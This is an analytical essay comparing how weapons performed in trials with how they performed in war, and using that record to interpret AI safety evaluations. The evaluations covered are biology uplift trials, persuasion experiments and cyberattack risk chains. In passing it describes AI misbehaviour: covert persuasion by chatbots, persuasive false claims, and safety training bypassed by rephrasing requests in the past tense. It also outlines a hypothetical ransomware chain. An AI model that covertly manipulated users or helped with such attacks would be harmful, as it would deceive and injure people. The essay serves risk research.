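Nobody publishes how often AI agents fail against real computer networks, but researchers in biology and persuasion have run randomised trials, which record failures as well as successes. AI models helped beginners much less with laboratory work than with written questions. They beat professional canvassers in paid online conversations, but hardly changed opinions when they argued covertly for eight weeks.

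A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets an AI model and who has only the tools they would otherwise use. The two groups are then alike on average in talent and effort, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Researchers call the improvement from using the model uplift. Combat records have no control group, which is why Haig's praise of tanks after Flers was weak evidence.

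Researchers ran the biology trials out of concern that AI models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. By early 2025 the models were already doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities.

### Novices on written and computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading AI models from mid-2025.

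The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, making it about 3.5 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5% to 28% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22%.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so the people without AI did not have to find it. Much of AI's advantage on the other sets may therefore have come from finding information quickly.

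The trial was less rigorous than its size suggests. It randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a technical background to groups, and most of them did a single computer task. The other ten answered the written questions over two months, with and without AI in turn. Comparing each person's own answers removes differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample of novices.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. About 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so their difficulty was in using the answers well.

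### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a similar comparison with real equipment. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had the internet alone.

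The five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safer virus that cannot reproduce without help. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without. The rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

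| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the three core rates gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, far below the actual results. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the others, much as a missile crew that has spotted a vehicle is probably working on a clear day, which helps with the later steps too. The AI group is ahead in the multiplied rates but was behind in the final count. That reversal means little, because only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks and two more successes would have put the AI group in front.

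### What so few successes can show

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and about 150 people would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than they expected. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from about 7% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

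The trial therefore can't confirm or rule out a modest uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. But the interval excludes the three-and-a-half-fold gain from the written tasks. Both trials used models of about the same age, so the models probably don't explain the difference in results, though the tasks and participants also differed.

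There is better evidence that AI helped with the intermediate steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

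An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was too small to show whether AI helped. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

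The AI group had four successes after a second attempt. The published total for the other group is three, but the individual results add up to two. Specialists also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

The usual explanation for the weak laboratory results is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can hardly put into words. Some evidence fits this explanation. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video instructed volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

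The results for individual tasks fit less well. Of the core tasks, the researchers had expected growing cells to depend most on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and AI seemed to help most there. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, where participants mainly needed to know which materials to choose, and the models often got that wrong.

In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation reexamined the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Newer models could help novices considerably more if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but would help only a little if lack of hands-on skill was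 the larger part.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
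|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, largely because they overestimated untrained people. They expected AI to multiply success by only 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double success. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, just as weapons designers can misjudge an ordinary crew.

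The results changed the forecasters' estimates of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would raise it to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their original estimate, since causing an outbreak takes many steps beyond these tasks.

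### Newer models, experts and practice

The strongest objection to the laboratory trial is that it tested older models. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. They had just learned that their first guesses were too high, so they may have overcorrected.

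Better scores on written tests would not answer the objection, because those scores were already high in 2025. Newer tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. The 100 tasks in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results, but the tasks are still done on a screen.

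The participants were also novices. An expert can notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, and may lack only one or two steps of a process that a novice would fail at many points. AI could therefore help experts more, even if it barely helped novices. Evidence from working scientists is mixed so far. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory. That report covers ordinary research and is not a controlled comparison.

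A third concern is that a determined person with months to spare might learn to use the models better than the participants did. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. However, the participants who used AI most did not do significantly better at growing cells, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth.

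The trial also made some steps easier than they would be for a real attacker. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they could attempt the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. But they could not ask other people for help, as a real attacker could. The results could therefore overstate or understate the potential for harm.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed these limits in an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. He proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that companies run before each release still indicate what they seem to. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of written biology questions. Time and skilled staff are scarcer than money, since a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model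 and releasing it. Trials with experts would be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

### Persuasion in paid conversations

Persuading someone in conversation needs no laboratory work, so there are fewer steps between a model's skill with words and its effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that skill in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 paid online participants. In three of the four experiments, an AI model or a person tried to change a participant's view of a British policy question. The participants did not know which they were talking to.

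| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

The measurements are relative to a control group that chatted about something unrelated to politics. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000, but none of the people tested beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

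The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

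The setting also suited the AI, because the canvassers had to type to strangers. Their firm had previously raised about £36 per donor for the charity. Giving away part of a bonus is also a choice about real money, but a much smaller one.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that only 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so most of the fading probably happens early.

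### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

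Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the estimated effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The treatments differed in more than their setting, so that tenfold gap is not purely a degradation factor. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot could argue its position only when an opportunity arose. People may seldom have raised the subject, or they may have resisted the arguments they heard, and the average effect alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

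Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) built their experiments around those steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In a paid survey, nearly everyone receives the message, just as a target on a firing range sits in the open. If only one voter in twenty would sit through an open conversation that moved them 21 points, the average change across all voters would be about 1 point.

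Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a conversation like those in the experiments. One of them, Joshua Kalla, had also worked on the kind of experiment they criticise. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had found that leading models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements did.

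### Persuasion outside the experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to very persuasive models, yet there is no sign of large effects on the public. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that models' ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence. The lack of visible effects is some evidence against large ones, but private conversations leave few public traces, and without a control group it would be hard to tell a small change in opinion from the effect of ordinary news.

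CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that some campaigns were using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Voters can ignore a text, so reaching people is still difficult. A small average effect could still matter if it applied to enough people. Hundreds of millions use chatbots every week, so a developer that biased its own chatbot would already have an audience. The covert experiment is the closest test of that case, and it found an average effect of 1 point on one policy over eight weeks.

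*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy questions tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The questions were chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them. A simple label had little effect. A campaign that hid its use of AI would not issue such a warning, so this countermeasure depends on rules that make developers or campaigns disclose what their chatbots are for.

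## What the cases share and where they differ

Two very different weapons, a chatbot that persuaded paid volunteers and a musket that hit a long screen, did far less outside their trials. The table compares thirteen cases, including two in which the weapon did better outside the trial.

| Case | What testers or observers saw first | What happened in use | Main cause of the gap | Time to close it |
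|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow | Bolts that pierced shields and armour | The Genoese at Crécy fled early | Conditions of use: slow reloading without cover | Never in the open; no gap to close behind walls |
| Musket | 40% of shots hit a long screen at 140 metres | About 0.1% caused a casualty at Vitoria | Conditions of use | Never; rifles in Vietnam also took hundreds of rounds |
| Early machine gun | 88% of rounds hit at 800 metres | The French mitrailleuse did little in 1870, except in defence | Missing doctrine | 44 years, until the trenches of 1914 |
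| Tank | One prototype crossed every obstacle | 37% went into action at Flers | Reliability | 23 months: 99% at Amiens |
| Daylight bombing | About 90% of bombs within 1,000 feet, going by practice drops | 16% in 1943 | Conditions of use, made worse by fighters and flak | One to two years, for bombs aimed by eye |
| Air-raid casualties | 50 a ton in a few raids on London | 15 to 20 a ton in large cities | Measuring the wrong thing | Does not apply |
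| Sparrow missile | 57% success at the test centre | 13% in combat | Reliability and supply | Over 20 years, with a new version |
| Patriot against Scuds | Success in every test | 9% on strong evidence, 59% by the Army's count | Conditions of use: targets unlike those in the tests | Unclear; later versions have different hardware |
| Excalibur shell | 97% worked properly | Hit rate fell from over 50% to under 10% | Opponent's response | Not closed; Ukraine stopped firing it |
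| UMPK glide bomb | A crude kit that analysts took for a stopgap | Very hard to stop | Opponent had no countermeasure | The gap ran the other way |
| AI in cyberattacks | No model of 2025 could finish the main test network | Attackers using one broke into several real organisations | Conditions of use: attackers chose their targets | The gap ran the other way |
| AI help for novices in biology | 3.5 times the accuracy on written and computer tasks | No visible gain in finishing the core laboratory tasks | Measuring the wrong thing | Unknown |
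| AI persuasion | 21 points from one open conversation | 1 point from eight weeks of covert argument | Conditions of use | Unknown |

Assigning one main cause to each case takes judgement because the causes overlap. The mitrailleuse, for instance, suffered from both untrained crews and a lack of doctrine.

### Which causes mattered where

Differences between test conditions and conditions of use explain the most cases and some of the largest gaps. On the range the shooter had a clear target and time to aim, and in the persuasion surveys the volunteers had agreed to listen. Armies closed this kind of gap mainly by making individual aim matter less, and seldom by getting frightened people to aim better. For example, they fixed a machine gun's fire along a line or dropped coloured markers for a whole force of bombers.

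Poor reliability and supply problems did the most harm to complicated machines in their first years of service. Testers can find these faults without an enemy, as the fleet's practice firings of the Sparrow showed, but fixing them was harder. The tank improved within two years because its crews sent back constant reports during a war, while the Sparrow's hit rate barely rose until engineers replaced much of the missile.

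The opponent's response matters most for weapons that depend on something the enemy can interfere with, such as a faint satellite signal. It also tends to come later than breakdowns do. German guns became the tank's main problem only in 1918, after the Tank Corps had solved most of the mechanical ones, and Excalibur did well for weeks before Russian jamming made it less effective. NDU Press (2021) describes the Western Front after 1914 as a race in which each side tried to adapt faster than the other. A performance gap caused by the opponent may never close permanently. It can shrink and widen again from month to month, as it has with Ukraine's interception rates, so any figure for it needs a date.

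Missing doctrine took longest to fix in the case of the machine gun. The mechanism worked well enough by the 1880s, but armies took another generation and suffered heavy casualties before they learned how it would change an attack.

Some trials measure the wrong thing, and repeating them more carefully does not help. The Air Staff could not have learned how many bombs would land in fields by counting casualties in the London raids more exactly. Similarly, written biology questions measured only written answers.

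### Why forecasts lean high

Forecasts are too high partly because of luck. Armies tend to buy the design that did best in trials, and the best score usually includes some good fortune. Suppose ten missile designs each have a true hit rate of 50%, and testers fire 20 of each. On average, the winner will score about 67%. In service it will hit 50% of the time, even if the conditions are identical and nobody cheated in the trials.

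Human judgement also contributes to the gap between demonstration and use. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) examines grand claims about American weapons since 1945, including the rail gun, which uses powerful magnetic fields to throw a projectile at more than five times the speed of sound. A Navy research official called it a "revolutionary leap", and test shots did reach such speeds. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021, after 15 years and about $500 million. The heat wore out the barrels quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships had too little electricity to spare. The tests had shown that the gun could fire a very fast projectile, which was only one of the things it had to do to work as a weapon.

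The airborne laser was a large chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747, meant to destroy ballistic missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former Air Force secretary, suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. In May 2011 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, pointed out that the plan required a fleet of 747s to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. The Pentagon mothballed the laser that December.

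Lin gives psychological, cultural and organisational reasons for such optimism. One psychological reason is limited attention. An official who watches a test interceptor hit its target judges it by that hit and overlooks the absence of decoys. People also ask for less proof of good news than of bad news. Developers credit early hits to their own skill and blame misses on the weather.

The cultural reasons come partly from the Second World War, after which many Americans credited victory to radar and the atomic bomb. The American armed forces also prize a "can-do" attitude, which makes an engineer who voices doubts sound disloyal. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. A RAND study found that the program's managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

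Organisations reward optimism too. A programme manager's first concern is that the programme survives, and it may lose money to a rival if the manager reports on it frankly. The services also compete for the same budget. In *New Tech, Old Traps*, a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, Lin adds that nobody fully understands a very large programme, which leaves more room for bias. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a manager is misleading Congress or sincerely mistaken, and the effect on the budget is the same.

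Planners are also prone to the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy will not respond. In the early 1970s the United States fitted missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. Officials expected this lead to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon copied the idea, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones.

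Lin's examples show that excessive optimism exists, but not how common it is, because they are technologies that had attracted extravagant praise. Some of the quotations come from manufacturers' advertising. Lin also accepts that some optimism is necessary, since nobody would build anything if everyone expected it to fail. Some forecasts have been too pessimistic. European generals had a low opinion of the machine gun before 1914, and in 1977 Congress's auditors criticised the satellite system that became GPS because its future users had not formally shown that they needed it.

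### Short runs and long runs

Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. According to Lin, early forecasts concentrate on the obvious use, which is often held back by missing parts or poor infrastructure. Later, engineers fix the problems and users find indirect applications that nobody predicted. Electricity, for example, became important in war through radios and radar, not by electrocuting enemy soldiers. Portable GPS receivers weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, but American forces now worry about depending on GPS too much.

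*Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), by Trevor Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, reports that engineers hoped to let soldiers fight real battles through remotely controlled machines steered by television. Armies could then test weapons in combat without risking lives. The engineers expected a working prototype within two years. Soldiers began fighting through cameras in large numbers nearly sixty years later, in Ukraine, where people on the ground had no such protection.

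The tank and the machine gun fit the law well. But the law does not specify how long the short run or the long run lasts, so its defenders can always say that a disappointing weapon needs more time. The evidence for its second half is also biased. As Lin notes, people hear little about innovations that experience showed were not worth the trouble, so most weapons with a long record to examine are ones that succeeded.

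### Dupuy on tactics

Dupuy thought the delay came mainly from tactics. The 1964 study lists 18 major advances in weapons, from the long Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. In modern times, 15 to 20 years typically passed between a weapon's invention and its adoption, and about 20 more before an army used it fully. The arquebus, an early handgun, took some 50 years. Its users were defenceless while reloading, until armies trained the front man in each file to fire and walk to the back as the next man stepped up.

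The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) lists the only six systems in which Dupuy judged that weapons and tactics clearly matched and brought decisive victories with light losses. They include Alexander's pikemen, the English armies of the longbow era and the German armoured attacks of 1940. Apart from nuclear weapons, Dupuy found no weapon that had changed the conduct of war or the balance of power by itself.

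Soldiers facing new weapons also adapt, mainly by spreading out. Enemy action killed 21.3 of every 1,000 Union soldiers a year in the American Civil War, 12 of every 1,000 American soldiers in the First World War and 9 in the Second, although weapons had become far deadlier. These figures exaggerate the effect of spreading out, because modern armies keep more of their soldiers in supply and support jobs far from the fighting. A Dupuy Institute comparison that avoids some of this problem found that loss rates of men and tanks in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War were close to those in the intensive battles of the Second World War.

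Dupuy's group judged an army's mastery of a weapon partly by whether the army attacked effectively with it and suffered far fewer casualties. If victory with few casualties shows that tactics fit, the claim that weapons win only when tactics fit is close to true by definition. A better test would judge the tactics before the battle. Some weapons also need no new system. Russian pilots could drop glide bombs in much the same way as ordinary bombs, only from farther away, and the effect came within about a year. Better training did little for the Sparrow, which needed better electronics.

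### Kuo on harmful innovation

Dupuy would advise a disappointed army to keep working on its tactics, but Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, warns that the effort can leave the army weaker than before. Kuo argues that the danger is greatest when a service's duties grow while its budget shrinks. Its officers then adopt a new weapon that they expect to do more for less, and pay for it by cutting older forces. They rush the testing and explain away unfavorable results, for instance by saying that an experimental unit does not represent the finished force. In war, the new weapon performs worse than expected, and the service's older skills have declined.

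Kuo's main case is British armour between the world wars. Kuo argues that the army embraced the tank so eagerly that it formed brigades almost entirely of tanks, with little infantry or artillery to help them, whereas the usual account is that conservative generals held the tank back. The brigades did poorly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 against German forces that combined all three. Part of the problem was that the British had forgotten what they learned at Amiens, that tanks needed infantry to deal with field guns.

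Only the British case directly tests the theory, and Kuo uses the German one for comparison. The two armies also differed in many other ways, including their commanders and equipment. But the mechanism is plausible, and the US Navy's loss of gunnery expertise before the Vietnam War looks like a milder case. Kuo (2022) concludes that the abilities an armed force gives up may matter as much as those it gains. Tuck (2023), who draws on Kuo, points out that old weapons often stay useful beside new ones. Ukrainian soldiers told a reporter that their Maxim gun worked very well against massed attacks.

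### Remembered failures and missing ones

The eleven shortfalls in the table might reflect what historians choose to write about. A missile that fails in its first battle leads to an inquiry and several books, while a shell that performs as expected appears only in supply records. If half of 100 new weapons disappoint, and historians write about 80% of those and 20% of the rest, readers will find 40 disappointments and 10 successes and conclude that four in five new weapons disappoint.

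The table leaves out the rail gun and the airborne laser because they were cancelled before reaching a battle. This creates the opposite bias, since counting them as failures would make new weapons look worse. Scholars of military innovation have also concentrated on successes, according to Kuo. One of them, Stephen Rosen, searched for a clear American example of a harmful innovation and found none. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

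A researcher could get a fairer sample by drawing weapons at random from *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), then compare their trials with their first battles. The data set records when every state adopted each of 29 kinds of weapon, including small arms, tanks, helicopters and armed drones. The sample would still leave out anything that no army adopted, and many of the older trials have left no usable records.

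### Two weapons that met or beat their promise

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception. On 16 July 1945 American scientists exploded a plutonium bomb on a tower in New Mexico. On 9 August a bomb of the same design exploded over Nagasaki with about the same force, roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. Smoke and cloud had hidden the first target, the city of Kokura, and the bomb burst about three kilometres from the aiming point in Nagasaki. It still destroyed much of the city because the blast was wide enough to make up for the error. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three days earlier had never had a full-scale test.

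Historians still debate how far the atomic bomb caused Japan's surrender. When the Berlin blockade began in 1948, the United States had no policy, tactics or doctrine for using the bomb in ground combat.

Laser-guided bombs also did better than earlier bombing would have suggested. One crew member points a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times between 1965 and 1968 without bringing it down. In May 1972, a single raid by F-4s with laser-guided bombs brought it down. F-4s were still missing with about nine in ten of their Sparrow missiles. A bridge stands still, like a target on a range, and the North Vietnamese could not jam the laser, though cloud could block it, as it had on a raid in April.

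In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer place these early guided weapons among those that did devastating damage without necessarily bringing victory. They find that few weapons transform war. Forecasters can also be right about several weapons and badly wrong about another. In 1925 the British writer Basil Liddell Hart foresaw the importance of aircraft, tanks and submarines but greatly overrated poison gas.

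### How far the rule holds

The best support for the claim that new weapons underperform their demonstrations comes from the arithmetic of the chain of steps needed to use them, not from which cases historians remember. If a trial assumes that a step will succeed, real use can only lower that step's success rate, so performance will fall unless another step goes better in the field. The atomic bomb was an exception because its power made up for failures elsewhere in the chain.

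Whether a weapon changes a war less than people predict depends on how good the prediction was, so the arithmetic gives no reason to expect it. The machine gun and the glide bomb both exceeded low expectations.

The record also provides no single correction that planners could apply to every weapon. The degradation factor was about 2.7 for the tank at Flers, 4.4 for the Sparrow and 6 for bombs aimed at a 1,000-foot circle in 1943. For the musket at Vitoria it was about 110, even after allowing for the gaps between men. Part of that spread comes from the choice of denominator, but no choice would bring the musket close to the tank. A planner who knew only that new weapons underperform could not tell whether to order three times as many or a hundred times as many.

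## Estimating field effect from an AI evaluation

To predict harm from an AI system's test score, a forecaster has to estimate the drop in performance one step at a time, because no single factor converts a trial result into a combat result. The forecaster lists the steps between the model and the harm, marks those the test covered, and estimates a range for the probability of success at each of the others. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the chance that one attack succeeds. Multiplying that chance by the number of attacks per year and the damage from each success gives the expected yearly damage, which the forecaster can correct with field data.

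By 2025, few people had tried to estimate field effect from an AI evaluation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study by the research group SaferAI, pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to a concrete threat, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key.

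### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what happens in the real world. It concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that understanding the risk requires studying how different people use a system after its release. Tests also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

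One of the few clear measurements of the gap between test and field performance comes from hospitals. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

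An AI evaluation can overstate or understate field effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a narrow test can exaggerate a model's practical performance or miss behaviour that matters. It also distinguishes what a model can do from how often it would try. Forecasting attacks that nobody ordered therefore also requires estimating the chance that the model attempts one. Forecasting crime instead requires estimating the chance that people who already have the intent can get a model that will cooperate.

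### One attack, step by step

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to hold small firms to ransom, and they already have a model without working safeguards. Testers reported that this model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. It started on a machine inside the network, and nobody defended the network.

| Step | Did the test cover it? | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
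| Get into the firm's network | No | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Take over the network | Yes | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Finish before anyone stops the attack | No | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Do damage that backups cannot undo | No | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Whole chain | | 0.1% | 2.2% | 14% |

The range for the tested step is a 90% confidence interval. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs could have a true success rate from about 30% to 85%. The other ranges are invented for illustration, and a real forecast would take them from experts or records of past attacks. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

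The best guess for the whole chain is about a twenty-eighth of the test score, and the whole reduction comes from steps that nobody tested. The outer figures of 0.1% and 14% are too extreme, because each requires all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 0.5% to 6%. But they may not be independent, since a forecaster who overestimates small firms' security will set three of the four steps too low.

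The example can take the number of attacks and the damage from the model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that ten skilled criminal groups each attack 200 small firms a year and that each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. At a 2.2% success rate, about 43 of those 2,000 attacks would succeed and cost $35 million a year. The narrower range of 0.5% to 6% gives $8 million to $96 million.

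An improvement in the AI changes the result by very different amounts depending on where it falls:

| Change | Whole chain | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | $35 million |
| The model always takes over the network | 3.6% | $58 million |
| The chance of getting in doubles, to 30% | 4.3% | $69 million |
| Every step becomes half as likely again to succeed | 10.9% | $175 million |
| The same, but defenders halve the chance of finishing unnoticed | 5.5% | $87 million |

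A step that already works 60% of the time can improve only to 100%, so a perfect score on the test would raise the loss by only two-thirds. A step's success rate can double only if attackers currently fail at least half the time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) therefore looks for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require the most resources from attackers, using data that include more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Evaluators would learn more from testing these bottlenecks than from adding harder tasks to a stage that models already handle.

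Moderate gains at every step multiply the loss by five, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If AI also let the groups attack twice as many firms, the loss would reach $350 million.

### SaferAI's ransomware model

Murray and colleagues, from SaferAI and several other organisations, built nine models of this kind, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms has nine steps that can fail. The researchers first used industry reports and incident data to estimate each step's chance of success without AI. They then had a language model play five different specialists and estimate how those chances would change if attackers had the best AI of late 2025. They skipped the four steps that already worked at least 85% of the time.

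| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% |
| The other four steps together | 59% | 59% |
| Whole chain | 6.4% | 10.4% |

The whole chain improves by 63%, though no single step improves by more than about a fifth. The simulated experts also expected slightly more groups, more attacks per group and costlier damage. Multiplying the most likely values gives an annual loss of about $250 million with AI, compared with $102 million without it.

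The researchers' own simulation draws from the whole range of each estimate instead of multiplying the most likely values. With AI, its most common result is near $103 million, but 5% of results fall below $9 million and 5% above $1.75 billion. The match between $103 million and the $102 million without AI is a coincidence. The two figures measure different things, because the most common result in a distribution with such a long upper tail is well below the average.

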